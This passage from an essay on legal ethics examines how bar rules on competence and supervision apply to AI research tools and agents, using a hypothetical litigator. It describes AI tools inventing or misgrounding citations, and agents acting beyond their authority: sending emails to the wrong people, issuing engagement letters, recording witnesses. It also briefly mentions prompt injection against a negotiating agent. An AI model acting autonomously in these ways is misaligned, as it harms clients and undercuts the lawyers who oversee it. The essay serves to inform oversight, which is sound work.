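- which data sources it can reach, since the outline will omit the oldest repair logs if they sit in a folder the connector can't open;
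- when it may act without a prompt, for example by drafting a reply whenever the forklift company's lawyers email her;
- how it retrieves material, because a search by keyword and a search by meaning miss different documents;
- how it commonly fails, whether by inventing a source, misreading a real one or stopping before it has read everything.

The bar also requires lawyers to reassess a system periodically, because updates change it, and whenever they give it a new kind of legal task. An assistant that has summarised Ortiz's emails well for a year may still be bad at outlining depositions.

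Most legal research products depend on retrieval. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. The search can miss the right passage, or the model can misread a passage it has. A lawyer can catch a misreading by reading the cited source, but this won't reveal a case the search missed.

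Other bar bodies describe the duty to understand in similar terms. According to Muchman, the American Bar Association's Opinion 512 requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of a tool's capabilities and limitations, which they can gain by studying the tool or consulting someone who knows it. The Washington State Bar Association adds that lawyers must judge whether a tool suits the particular task, which may mean finding out how its developer trained it and whether the training data could skew its results. NWSidebar reports that Oregon lawyers may use client-intake agents only if they understand how the agents work, among other conditions.

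The Alabama State Bar comes closest to offering a usable test of competence. A lawyer should know what the tool does and doesn't do, its known limitations and risks, and how its outputs may fail. Choosing a tool without evaluating its accuracy may itself be incompetent. Lawyers should also keep a record of which tool they used and when, what they asked it to do, what it produced and how they checked the result.

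Warren finds the New York City Bar Association's "reasonable degree" standard too vague. He says most lawyers probably understand Excel to a reasonable degree, but he would bet that a large majority couldn't explain a pivot table. His comparison supports the bar committees' position as much as it weakens it, because a lawyer who never uses pivot tables doesn't need to explain one. A lawyer's use of the software determines what she needs to understand about it. Ortiz has to know whether her language model can read a scanned repair log, but not how it represents words.

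### How much checking is enough

Under the American Bar Association's Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must review an AI tool's output depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants a tool to summarise many long contracts wouldn't necessarily have to read them all if she had already compared its summaries of a smaller set with the contracts and found the summaries accurate. A tool designed for legal practice, or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, may also need less review, particularly if the lawyer's past experience with it gives her a reasonable basis for relying on its results.

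The Mississippi Bar's *Ethics Opinion No. 267* (2024) adopted this passage word for word and described the right approach as "trust but verify". Its committee also defended the sliding scale on practical grounds, arguing that lawyers would have no reason to use a tool if they had to repeat all of its work by other methods.

*American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026), an unsigned National Law Review article, criticizes both opinions. It argues that lawyers should initially treat AI output as unverified, and that experience with a tool is a weak reason to check it less, because the product may have changed since last week. The ABA's committee itself called these tools "a rapidly moving target". The article also says the contract example omits how much is at stake, whether the test set resembled the rest of the contracts, and whether the vendor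 changed anything between the test and the real job.

The article is right about updates, but it overstates the disagreement. Its main example is a lawyer who trusts a familiar research tool and ends up filing fake citations, which Opinion 512 doesn't permit. As the Alabama State Bar notes, the ABA's committee warned that submitting AI-generated work without independent verification can violate the rules on competence and candour to the court. The disagreement is about work that no judge will see, such as contract summaries, research memos and Ortiz's outline.

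For that work, a lot depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the job by hand. Finding a case on point might take Ortiz two hours, while confirming that it exists and reading the relevant page takes ten minutes. She can therefore check every citation and still save most of the time, so Mississippi's worry about repeating all the work doesn't arise. But she may have to read all the repair logs to find out whether the assistant missed an important one.

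The contract example also looks weaker given how little a small test can prove. Suppose a lawyer picks 30 contracts at random from 1,000, compares each with its AI summary and finds no errors. If the tool's true error rate is *p*, the chance of 30 clean results is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance doesn't fall below 5 percent until *p* reaches about 9.5 percent, so the tool could still be getting nearly one summary in ten wrong. To lower that error rate from 9.5 percent to 1 percent, she would need about 300 clean results. A test of 30 might be enough for sorting contracts into piles, but it would be a poor basis for telling a buyer that none of the 1,000 contains a change-of-control clause.

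The California bar requires lawyers to apply their own judgment to all AI outputs they use in providing legal services, even when they know the tool well. Alabama also tells lawyers to verify every citation against an authoritative database, compare factual summaries with the source documents, and have a second lawyer or senior paralegal review briefs before filing. The second review is hard for solo practitioners, who may have no one else to do it.

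### Error rates in legal research products

The ABA's committee cited a study by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, which the National Law Review article uses against the committee in the dispute over Opinion 512. The researchers tested commercial research tools in 2024, using a method they had registered in advance. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries, although their makers had marketed some of them as hallucination-free. A separate study found rates of at least 58 percent for general-purpose models.

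These figures cover much more than invented cases. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper from the University of British Columbia, describes the remaining errors in such tools as answers that are incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that their sources don't support them. Warren's 2025 claim that "Lexis and Westlaw don't hallucinate cases" could therefore be nearly true without making the products safe to rely on, though he gives no evidence for it. *Commit or Abstain?* describes filings before a federal court in October 2026 whose author conceded that some of their legal propositions came unchecked from Westlaw's AI.

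The Stanford study is out of date because the vendors have since changed their products and the models behind them. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that LexisNexis and Westlaw sell for surveying the law of all fifty states. The test used 1,647 yes/no questions about state unemployment insurance and compared the answers with tables that US Department of Labor attorneys had compiled by hand. Westlaw AI was right 58 percent of the time and Lexis+ AI 64 percent, compared with the 50 percent that answering yes to every question would have scored.

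Westlaw AI answered yes far too often, with 596 false positives, while Lexis+ AI found only 29 percent of the provisions it should have. One question was whether a state may recover overpaid food stamps by deducting them from unemployment benefits. For Alaska, Westlaw AI wrongly answered yes, citing real provisions on food stamp recovery and child support that do not authorize such deductions. A lawyer who checked only that the provisions existed would have accepted the answer.

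Small changes in how a lawyer asks a question can also change the answer. When Afane and colleagues put 24 of the questions to Lexis+ AI three states at a time instead of all fifty at once, 12 of the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66 to 83 percent. A lawyer who had tested the product one way would have learned little about how it performed the other way, which supports the National Law Review article's complaint about relying on experience.

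Some of the researchers had helped develop a rival tool, STARA, which scored 83 percent, so the comparison isn't neutral. After finding that many of STARA's apparent errors were provisions the government attorneys had missed, they raised its score to 92 percent. They didn't make the same correction for all the commercial products' results, but they did check Westlaw's apparent false positives on three types of question and found that 5 of 47 were correct. If that share held throughout, Westlaw's accuracy would rise by only about four points, so the missing correction doesn't explain its poor result. The researchers also had to shorten the background to their questions to fit Westlaw's 300-character limit. The test covered one field of law and one type of product, and Ortiz's case depends on the law of a single state.

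False citations in briefs drafted with ordinary chatbots are a separate problem. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been free ChatGPT's default, and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. About 25 percent of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

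OpenAI has released several stronger models since then, so 6.57 percent shouldn't be read as the current rate. The reversal still matters, because a lawyer who tested ChatGPT in 2024 and then checked its work less would have done so while the tool got worse. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify. Liu and colleagues counted only citations to cases that didn't exist or whose names and references didn't match. They left out real cases cited for something they never decided, so the full error rates were probably higher.

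### Checking citations with software

Under the approach in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, a lawyer should go beyond the easy check that a case exists and ask whether the authority supports the exact claim, in the right jurisdiction and court, at the right date and at the same stage of a case. Suppose the assistant cites a real decision that a forklift service company had a duty to inspect mast chains. The decision won't help Ortiz much if it comes from another state, or if the court was only deciding whether to let the claim proceed.

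Software can do part of this checking. Liu and colleagues took excerpts from real appellate briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added some faulty case summaries written by AI. GPT-5, running as an agent that could search the web and a free case-law database, found 84.4 percent of the errors. But only 40.8 percent of its warnings were right, so a lawyer checking them would have spent more than half her time on passages with nothing wrong. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the newer Opus 4.8 model, found only 62.8 percent of the errors, but 76.1 percent of its warnings were right.

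GPT-5 caught 95.2 percent of altered quotations, 83.2 percent of misrepresented holdings, and 52.8 percent of wrong page references. It missed so many wrong page references partly because free databases often lack page numbers. The free database used in the test also had no entry for 132 of the genuine citations, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of those as false. A checker connected to Westlaw or Lexis would avoid many of these problems. Even so, a tool that misses about one error in six can supplement but not replace a lawyer's own reading of the cases.

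### Small error rates over ten steps

The studies so far mostly measure single answers or citations. An assistant that uses tools works through a chain of steps, which the California bar warns can compound the risk from hallucinations. Preparing the outline, for example, might take ten steps, including identifying the right forklift, finding its logs, reading the dates, and matching each repair to a mechanic.

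If each of a task's ten steps goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

| Error rate per step | Chance of at least one error in ten steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 4.9 percent |
| 1 percent | 9.6 percent |
| 2 percent | 18.3 percent |
| 5 percent | 40.1 percent |

An assistant that gets each step right 95 percent of the time would therefore produce a flawless result only about six times in ten.

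Real errors tend to cluster, whereas the table treats them as independent. If the assistant picks the wrong serial number in step one, the other nine steps may all concern the wrong truck. With the same error rates per step, clustering makes a completely clean run more likely than the table suggests, but it also makes the bad runs worse. An assistant may also notice and fix an early mistake, and some mistakes don't matter, such as a misspelled street name in a lawyer's note to herself.

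Based on this calculation, Ortiz also has a reason to check partway through. If she could catch four out of five errors after each step, the error rate per step would fall from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the chance that at least one error remains after ten steps would fall from 40.1 to 9.6 percent. But stopping ten times would use up much of the time she hoped to save. Checking the assistant's list of chosen documents once, early on, would probably give her most of the benefit, because every later step depends on that list.

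### Whether reviewers notice

Checking works only if the lawyer finds the errors, which is harder when most of the output is right. The California bar warns that generative AI can lead people to trust it too much because it sounds confident and imitates human answers well.

Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that a run of good output is itself dangerous. In their simulated brief, the model repeats some facts, produces six passages of correct law and then invents a case. A lawyer who checked the opening paragraphs would have relaxed just before the fabrication. They conclude that spot checks are dangerously inadequate and that fabrication is a foreseeable result of how the models work.

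The paper's simulation is weak evidence for this. It reduces a language model to a single component that chooses among four kinds of content, each represented by a few hand-assigned numbers. Those numbers count against the paper's claim that the lawyer's unsettled legal question tips the model into falsehood. Before weighting, each part of that question lowers the falsehood's score relative to correct law by 0.12, while each passage of correct law raises it by 0.08. The simulation includes no human readers, so the lawyer's growing trust is an assumption.

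Basic probability is enough to make the case against spot checks, without the physics. If one of a brief's 40 citations is false and the lawyer checks ten at random, she has a 75 percent chance of missing it. At the 1.23 percent error rate that Liu and colleagues measured for the best model, and assuming that errors are independent, about 39 percent of 40-citation briefs would contain at least one false citation. At GPT-5.1's rate, about 93 percent would.

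Careful people also miss errors in work they did without AI. The checking software in Liu and colleagues' study found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had left in the original briefs. The Department of Labor attorneys, who spend months each year on their survey of unemployment law, had missed 135 provisions that STARA found. These examples don't measure how well lawyers review AI drafts, but they suggest that human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

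In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented case, from errors of omission, such as a controlling decision that the tool never found. Williams argues that reviewing the output can't reveal an omission, even in principle, because nothing on the page shows what is missing. A lawyer would have to redo the work to find it.

That goes a little too far, because Ortiz already knows some of what a good outline should contain. She could pick five important repair logs without telling the assistant which ones, then check whether they all appear in the outline. Two missing logs would show that the search was poor, while finding all five would give her some reassurance about the rest, though not proof. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes a related approach to summaries of testimony. It treats some false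 output as inevitable and aims to help the reader by pointing out omissions and unsupported claims.

### The evidence lawyers would need

Williams, who works at a New York appellate court and the University at Buffalo, published his paper in July 2026. He compares New York's rules and guidance on AI with research on appropriate reliance, which means acting on a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers have measured this for decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics by tracking how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

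To rely on a legal AI tool appropriately, a lawyer would need to know how often it fails at her task, how serious the failures are and how likely she is to catch them. According to Williams, existing studies of legal AI measure only how often tools fail, for a few products at single points in time, and their methods differ too much to compare. The New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent benchmarks aren't available. Many lawyers who follow Alabama's instruction to review a tool's published accuracy rates will therefore find none that fit their work.

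Williams argues that legal institutions have filled the gap with procedure, such as training, checklists and a signature certifying that someone reviewed the document. His example is *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in which a lawyer filed hallucinated material although his firm had a written policy requiring independent verification. Williams thinks the policy failed because it didn't say how much verification the tool and task required. But if the lawyer had looked up each citation, as the policy apparently required, he would probably have found the false ones without knowing the tool's error rate.

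Error rates matter more where checking everything is impractical. Williams sees a "verification-value paradox" in such cases, in which the time a lawyer spends verifying can cancel out the time the tool saved. A lawyer who can't feasibly verify everything can decline the task, do it without AI, split off the parts she can check, or accept some risk on what she can't check. Ortiz would do best to split the task. The assistant could put the repairs in date order, which she can check against the logs, and she could decide for herself which repairs to ask the manager about.

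Williams finds good evidence in only one area, technology-assisted review, in which software sorts large sets of documents by whether they are relevant to a case. The set is fixed, so lawyers can label a sample by hand and estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found. Courts have accepted the method for more than a decade. Williams doubts that the same statistics can work for generated text, because each document is unique. But he also calls for measured failure rates on each type of legal task, and those would be statistics about generated text. Agreeing on what counts as an error in a legal argument is probably the harder problem.

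His analysis covers chat-based tools. He expects agents to be harder to evaluate because their results also depend on the systems they connect to and on how work passes from one tool to another. None of the studies described above tested an assistant working through a firm's own email and documents, so Ortiz has no published error rate for the task she has given it.

### Whether competence could require AI

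Some in the profession have begun to ask whether a lawyer may refuse to use AI. According to Williams, a New York State Bar Association task force in 2024 raised the possibility of a duty to use AI, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers published a white paper in 2026 on defenders' duty to use it ethically. The Alabama State Bar predicts that AI will become "an actual standard of basic competence". An article published by the State Bar of Michigan warns that lawyers who neglect competence in generative AI could serve clients inefficiently and poorly, and so might breach their duties.

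Lawyers have already had to adopt other technology. Court rules in many places now require electronic filing, and few clients would accept a lawyer who researched only in printed books. If an AI tool reliably found more of the relevant law in less time, a lawyer who ignored it would do worse work and charge her client more for it.

Muchman replied in 2024 that email and computerised research had become part of competent representation, but that it was too early to say the same of generative AI. The Washington committee quotes a legal technology writer who says competence doesn't oblige lawyers to become early adopters. Williams adds that a duty to use AI would force lawyers to confront the lack of evidence, since they would have to know which tools were good enough. He also notes that vendors, who have an interest in the answer, are among those asking whether it is ethical not to use their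 products.

The models have improved a great deal since Muchman wrote, but a general duty to use AI still looks hard to justify. In Afane and colleagues' test, STARA found provisions that a team of government attorneys had missed, while the two commercial products did little better than guessing. A lawyer who met such a duty by buying either product would have served her client badly. Williams also describes a study in which law professors generally preferred AI answers on contract law to answers by other professors. But the study measured which answers the professors thought were better for students, and a well-written answer can still be wrong.

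Any duty to use AI is therefore likely to develop task by task, starting where a lawyer can't do the work thoroughly without software. If the forklift company hands over ten thousand pages on Monday and Ortiz must question its manager on Thursday, she can't read them all. Refusing to use AI would mean leaving most of them unread, and her client could fairly question whether she had met her duty of thoroughness. Older document-review software might be enough to meet that duty, and courts already know how to test such software. If there were only forty repair logs, she could read every page herself, and her client would have no grounds under Rule 1.1 to complain that she had done so.

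## Supervision: who answers for the assistant and what it may not do alone

Ortiz can correct a deposition outline before she uses it, but she can't recall an email her AI assistant has already sent. Suppose the assistant sends her notes on the value of the case to the wrong engineer. If a paralegal had done this, a disciplinary authority would apply Rule 5.3. It would ask whether the firm had suitable measures in place, whether Ortiz had supervised the paralegal properly, and whether she had ordered the email or learned of it in time to stop it. But the rule refers to a "person", and bar bodies disagree about how it applies to software.

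### Three approaches to Rule 5.3

The Florida Bar's board of governors asked its ethics committee whether a lawyer must supervise generative AI under the standard for nonlawyer assistants, according to *Florida considers guidance for lawyers' use of AI*, a notice from CLEAR, an association of professional regulators.

In January 2024, the Florida Bar acknowledged in Opinion 24-1 that the state's rule defines an assistant as "a person" but found that many of the rule's standards offer useful guidance for AI. Under the opinion, firms must have policies that keep AI's work compatible with lawyers' duties, just as they do for staff. Lawyers must review that work whenever they would review a paralegal's, even if another company runs the software. The bar compared the dangers to those of relying on "inexperienced or overconfident nonlawyer assistants".

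This analogy helps lawyers decide what to do, but it may not support a disciplinary charge by itself. When the bar listed the rules a lawyer might break by failing to verify AI research, it included those on competence, frivolous claims, candour to the court and truthfulness to others, but not the rule on nonlawyer assistants.

Oregon took a different approach in February 2026. The Oregon State Bar's Formal Opinion 2026-208, *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications*, applies the lawyer's duty under Rule 5.3 mainly to the company that supplies the chatbot. The lawyer must ensure that the supplier performs competently and protects confidential information, for example by checking its references, security policies and hiring practices. NWSidebar interprets the opinion as requiring lawyers to supervise the supplier, and as not treating the agent itself as an assistant.

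Oregon's approach fits the wording of the rule better than Florida's. The American Bar Association's *Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants* (Opinion 506, 2023) defines "nonlawyer" to include vendors who work under a lawyer's supervision, so a chatbot company can qualify. But the Oregon opinion is less clear-cut than NWSidebar suggests. In a passage on AI agents, the bar also relies on Rule 5.3 when it advises lawyers to approve an agent's autonomous actions, which would mean supervising the software as well as its supplier.

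The State Bar of California says in a footnote to its 2026 guidance that the duty of competence requires a lawyer to supervise "technological agents". Its guidance on Rules 5.1 and 5.3 is about the lawyers and staff who use AI. If Ortiz's paralegal runs the assistant, Ortiz therefore supervises the paralegal under Rule 5.3 and the assistant under Rule 1.1.

The New York State Bar Association seems to combine these approaches in the guidelines it approved in October. Guideline 9D covers the supervision of nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems, and Guideline 9E covers "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". Both are in the group on supervision, while competent use of AI has its own guideline. This arrangement suggests that New York lawyers should supervise an agent as well as understand it, and that software with the power to act needs more supervision than ordinary software.

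The American Bar Association's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), its national opinion on generative AI, gives less help on this point. Its summary lists a duty to supervise "employees and agents", but in 2024 the committee probably meant "agents" in the usual legal sense of people and companies that act for someone else.

| | Florida Opinion 24-1 | Oregon Opinion 2026-208 | California guidance |
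|---|---|---|---|
| What the lawyer supervises | The AI, by analogy with a human assistant | Mainly the company that supplies it | The AI, as part of her own competence |
| Main issue after an error | Whether she reviewed its work as she would a paralegal's | Whether she vetted and monitored the supplier | Whether she understood, set up and checked the tool properly |
| Weak point | The rule's text covers only persons | A sound product that the lawyer set up badly | An agent that no particular lawyer runs |

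### Blame, policies and other companies' software

Thomson Reuters' *Agentic AI in legal settings* argues that agentic systems make it unclear who is responsible, because conduct rules assume that lawyers make every material decision. Thomson Reuters has some interest in the subject, since it sells AI products to lawyers. The paper overstates the uncertainty, because Florida, Oregon and California all hold the lawyer responsible for the work. It is still unclear which rule the lawyer has broken and, in a firm with many lawyers, which of them has broken it.

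The three approaches would mostly lead to the same result for Ortiz's misdirected email. She had let the assistant send messages without asking her. A careful lawyer wouldn't give a new paralegal that freedom with settlement notes, so she would struggle to defend herself under Florida's analogy. She would also struggle under California's competence standard, because she either didn't know what the connector could do or ignored it. Under Oregon's approach, she could argue that the supplier had done nothing wrong, since the product worked as described and she had chosen the setting. An Oregon disciplinary authority would then have to rely on the competence or confidentiality rules.

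A lawyer's ignorance of what the assistant did might also matter more under one rule than another. Under Rule 5.3(c), a lawyer isn't personally responsible for a nonlawyer's misconduct if she neither ordered it nor knew of it. That limit is fair to a lawyer whose clerk disobeys clear instructions. If it covered software too, Ortiz could argue that she never ordered the email and learned of it too late. This argument wouldn't work under Rule 1.1, the competence rule, which treats the assistant as her tool and the email as her own act. She could still defend herself by showing that she had taken reasonable care, because that rule doesn't require perfection.

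The choice also affects what a firm's policy should cover. Under Florida's approach, a firm needs policies for the AI itself, whereas California's guidance on managers focuses on the people who use it. Suppose Ortiz's firm has an agent that checks court dockets at 2 a.m. and drafts emails about new deadlines. A policy that begins "any employee who uses AI must" wouldn't clearly apply, since nobody is using the agent at that hour. California's competence duty falls on the lawyer who deploys a system, but if the office manager switched the agent on for everybody, it is unclear which lawyer that is.

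Oregon's focus on suppliers is most useful when the product relies on other companies' software. The Oregon State Bar warns that a chatbot company may build on another business's software or connect to it, so client information can reach companies that the chatbot company's own policies don't mention. Lawyers should therefore also investigate the underlying products, both when they buy the chatbot and periodically afterwards. A small firm has no contract with those other companies, so in practice it will mostly supervise them by questioning its direct supplier.

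### Work reserved for lawyers

Florida's 2024 opinion bars lawyers from delegating to generative AI anything that might count as practising law. This includes negotiating claims and any other function that requires a lawyer's "personal judgment and participation". The Florida Bar took these limits from older opinions on what lawyers may delegate to human assistants.

A second Florida opinion, still in draft, would apply similar limits to agents. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports that under the draft, AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything that calls for a lawyer's own judgment.

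Ortiz's deposition on Thursday shows why judgment matters. If the maintenance manager says he "probably" replaced the mast chain, she has to decide at once whether to press him. Pressing him might produce a firmer answer that helps her client, or it might let him repair his story, and her choice will depend on his manner as well as his words. She could still use an assistant to prepare the outline. It is less clear how the draft would apply to software that listens to the testimony and suggests follow-up questions on her screen. If Ortiz chose which questions to ask, she would have a good argument that the judgment was still hers.

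The ban on negotiation is easier to dispute. For a $900 claim, where no lawyer could afford to spend an afternoon on the case, an agent that exchanged offers within a range approved by the client might recover some money. But each offer reveals something about what the client would accept, and an opponent could send the agent messages designed to find its limit or inject new instructions. Florida's 2024 opinion makes no exception for small claims or for clients who agree.

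The draft's example of an agent that manages a lawyer's calendar shows that clerical work can carry risks too. Given broad access, the agent could assign other agents to review the lawyer's emails, record and transcribe meetings, notify invitees and prepare agendas. The drafters warn that each task "presents its own risks". If Ortiz asked only for help with her calendar, the agent could still record a witness without authorisation, or send an invitation that shows the forklift company's lawyers the name of an expert she hasn't disclosed.

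The draft also recommends telling clients when they are communicating with an AI program or when an agent is recording their conversations with their lawyer. Lawyers should also warn clients that privilege may not protect the prompts, files and chat histories they create with an outside provider.

The draft is not in force. The Florida Bar's Board Review Committee on Professional Ethics is due to vote on it in the week of December 7, 2026. If the committee approves it, the board of governors would probably hold a final vote in the spring, and the wording could change before then. The bar's notice for its 2024 opinion, *Proposed Advisory Opinion 24-1 Regarding Lawyers' use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, invited comments from members before the board considered that draft. Even a final opinion would be advisory, like the 2024 one.

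California puts more weight on supervision than on the type of task. Under its guidance, lawyers must not let an agent decide substantive legal questions, advise clients, draft and file pleadings or otherwise represent anyone without "meaningful lawyer supervision and review". An agent may therefore draft a complaint if a lawyer properly reviews it.

The rule for courts is stricter. Lawyers must ensure that a lawyer reviews and approves every document before it goes to a court, and an AI system may not, on its own, file papers, contact the court or make statements in a lawyer's name. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026), in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, describe the review requirement as a direct response to the risks of hallucinations and autonomous filing. The working group behind the guidance had watched live demonstrations of agentic AI.

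If Ortiz reads a motion, approves it and has the assistant upload it to the court's website, she probably complies, because the filing isn't autonomous. If the assistant emails the judge's clerk on its own to ask for a free hearing date, she doesn't comply, even though the message is trivial. A firm can follow a rule that covers every message to a court much more easily than one that requires the software to recognise which messages matter.

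### Client intake under the Oregon opinion

The Oregon opinion allows law firms, with qualifications, to use chatbots and agents that talk to the public on their behalf. It describes an agentic system whose goal is to turn a visitor into a client. The system might create one agent to gather information, another to draft an engagement letter and a third to enter the details in the firm's records, all without human input. If an agent sends the letter to further that goal, the visitor could reasonably conclude that she has a lawyer.

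In Oregon, a lawyer-client relationship depends on the client's reasonable belief that it exists. Suppose a tenant writes to a law firm through its website at 11 p.m. on Friday about an eviction hearing on Tuesday, and the firm's AI assistant sends her an engagement letter within minutes. She may well stop looking for help. The firm could then owe her competence, diligence and communication in a case that none of its lawyers has heard of, and she could lose because nobody appeared for her.

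Florida's 2024 opinion recommends holding intake chatbots to the limits that already apply to human interviewers, who must identify themselves as nonlawyers, ask only for facts, and refer legal questions to the lawyer. These interviewers may not give legal advice on the matter or the representation agreement. Lawyers should also consider screening questions that limit the chatbot's communications with people who already have a lawyer. The Oregon State Bar is less specific and doesn't list the questions an intake agent may ask.

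Human intake staff can do more than this under the American Bar Association's Opinion 506. With training and supervision, they may:

- collect the names of the people involved, the relevant dates and the nature of the matter;
- run a first check for conflicts of interest, though a lawyer must decide whether a similar name is a real conflict;
- work out whether the matter falls within the lawyer's field;
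- answer general questions about fees and the process of representation;
- obtain a signature on the fee agreement, if the person always has an opportunity to talk to a lawyer.

The lawyer must respond if a prospective client asks what legal services she needs, wants to negotiate the fee or asks what the agreement means. Some questions are hard to classify. Staff could tell the tenant that the firm charges by the hour, but the committee warns that a simple question about how long the lawyer will spend may be about the representation. A language model can answer both questions fluently, so the firm should test whether its agent passes the question about the lawyer's time to a lawyer.

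Oregon is stricter than the American Bar Association on the last step. The association's 2023 opinion requires only that prospective clients have a chance to talk to the lawyer, whereas the Oregon State Bar says it is important for lawyers to interview each one before forming or proceeding with an attorney-client relationship. The stricter position makes sense for an agent, which may deal with dozens of people overnight. Human staff have faced limits too. The association's committee cites an Arizona decision that barred nonlawyers from having clients sign engagement agreements without a lawyer's involvement.

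An agent must not mislead people about a lawyer's expertise, experience or past results, and failing to identify itself as a chatbot may be misleading in itself. NWSidebar adds that an agent should not guarantee results or promise services the firm can't deliver. It also notes that if the agent quotes a fee, the firm may face a contractual problem as well as an ethical one. A tenant, for example, might hold the firm to an offer of "$300 to stop the eviction".

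The Oregon State Bar is also concerned about people who are in no state to choose a lawyer. A lawyer may not solicit someone who she knows, or reasonably should know, can't exercise reasonable judgment because of their physical, emotional or mental state. A human receptionist might notice that a caller is sobbing or heavily medicated, but a chatbot might miss this in a few typed lines.

Intake can also create a conflict with an existing client. If the tenant describes the weak points in her case and her landlord is a client of the firm, the firm may have to stop representing the landlord in the dispute. The bar tells lawyers to enter such prospective clients promptly into their conflict management system. A sensible design would go further and have the agent ask for the landlord's name and run the conflict check before asking what happened.

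The bar considers it prudent to notify a responsible lawyer automatically whenever an interaction might lead someone to think they have a lawyer. That lawyer should be able to review the exchange promptly and decide whether a lawyer-client relationship has formed, whether the firm has taken on other duties, and whether to take the case or tell the person the firm won't represent them. The firm may delegate this task to trained staff. The bar also says that lawyers should review all of a chatbot's communications to correct misstatements, and must be able to change its responses if necessary.

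Reading 200 conversations a week at three minutes each would take ten hours. The firm could reduce the work by limiting the agent to a short set of factual questions, which would leave less room for misstatements and make the transcripts quicker to read.

### What managers have to put in place

The State Bar of California applies the managers' duties under Rules 5.1 and 5.3 to AI. It says managing and supervising lawyers should set clear policies that cover agentic tools and periodically train lawyers and staff on the ethical and practical pitfalls of AI, including those of tools that work with little or no human direction. They should also update the policies and training as systems become more autonomous.

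Mohebbi and Brewer also describe proposed comments on AI for California rules including 5.1 and 5.3. These comments would need the state Supreme Court's approval. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page gives January 12, 2027 as the deadline for public comment on its AI amendments.

California's guidance on agents requires supervision, monitoring and access controls, but it doesn't mention activity logs or named reviewers. Oregon's "responsible lawyer" comes closer to a named reviewer. Firms still have to work out the details. A policy for Ortiz's firm could fit on one page if it stated:

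- which lawyer answers for each agent, and who takes over when that lawyer is away;
- what the agent may do alone, what needs approval and what the software blocks;
- who may add a connector or change a setting;
- what the log records, who reads it and how long the firm keeps it;
- when the firm will test the agent again.

Naming a person means that someone answers for the docket agent that runs at 2 a.m., even when nobody is using it. It also helps with intake, because if alerts go to a shared mailbox, each lawyer may assume that another has dealt with the tenant.

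The firm could train staff by having them practise on the product they use. Ortiz's paralegal needs to know which button saves a draft, which one sends it, and what the approval screen looks like when the address is wrong, and a general lecture on AI risks is unlikely to teach her that.

A useful log records each action, who approved it, when, and what the screen showed at the time. After the misdirected email, it would help the firm find out whether Ortiz approved the wrong address or the assistant sent the message without asking. But a firm that keeps a log also has a responsibility to read it. If a partner sees in the log that the assistant keeps choosing the wrong engineer and she does nothing, she will find it hard to say later that nobody could have known. If she never opens the log, she may lack the knowledge that Rule 5.3(c) requires, but a disciplinary authority could still find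 that the firm's measures were inadequate.

The State Bar of California says that a subordinate lawyer must not follow a supervisor's direction to use AI in a way that violates her own obligations, and must judge for herself whether it does. If a partner tells an associate to let the agent send discovery responses that no one has read, the associate has to refuse. That is a lot to expect of a first-year lawyer, and a written policy would give her a rule to cite.

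### When approval becomes a habit

Much of this depends on a person approving what the assistant does. The main objection is that someone who approves many actions will stop reviewing them. If Ortiz's assistant asked for her approval 50 times a day and 1 request in 500 was harmful, she would see a harmful request about once every ten working days, after hundreds of harmless ones. Reading the requests would also take her 50 minutes a day if each took a minute.

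The State Bar of California warns that agentic systems increase the risk that a lawyer will rely on automated processes without reviewing them as they happen. But neither its guidance nor the Oregon opinion cites any measurement of how well people review an agent's actions. Williams found that studies of legal AI don't measure how often lawyers catch a tool's errors, so the objection is plausible but untested for lawyers.

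One option is to require approval only for irreversible actions. Thomson Reuters considers these a particular danger of agents, because an agent can send a message to a client, file a document or update a record before anyone reviews it. By contrast, a reviewer often catches a flawed draft.

Some invented numbers illustrate what a firm would gain and lose. Over 1,000 working days, Ortiz's assistant would make 50,000 requests, of which 100 would be harmful. Suppose one request in ten is irreversible, including 10 of the 100 harmful ones. Suppose also that Ortiz catches 30 percent of the harmful requests she reviews when she has to approve every request, but 90 percent when she has to approve only the irreversible ones.

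| | Irreversible errors that get through | Reversible errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Ortiz approves everything | 7 | 63 |
| Ortiz approves only irreversible actions | 1 | 90 |

Selective approval would be better if the six extra irreversible errors under full approval would do more harm than the 27 extra reversible errors under selective approval, as they probably would if they were emails to opponents. But if Ortiz stayed attentive enough to catch 90 percent of the harmful requests even when every request needed her approval, full approval would be safer, because only one irreversible and nine reversible errors would get through.

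It can also be hard to tell which actions are reversible. If the docket agent enters the wrong deadline for an appeal, anyone can correct the entry in seconds, but once the real deadline passes, the client loses the right to appeal. A web search changes nothing in the firm's files, but the firm cannot withdraw any client information the search contained. A firm would therefore do better to require approval for any action that sends something outside the firm, deletes something or affects a deadline.

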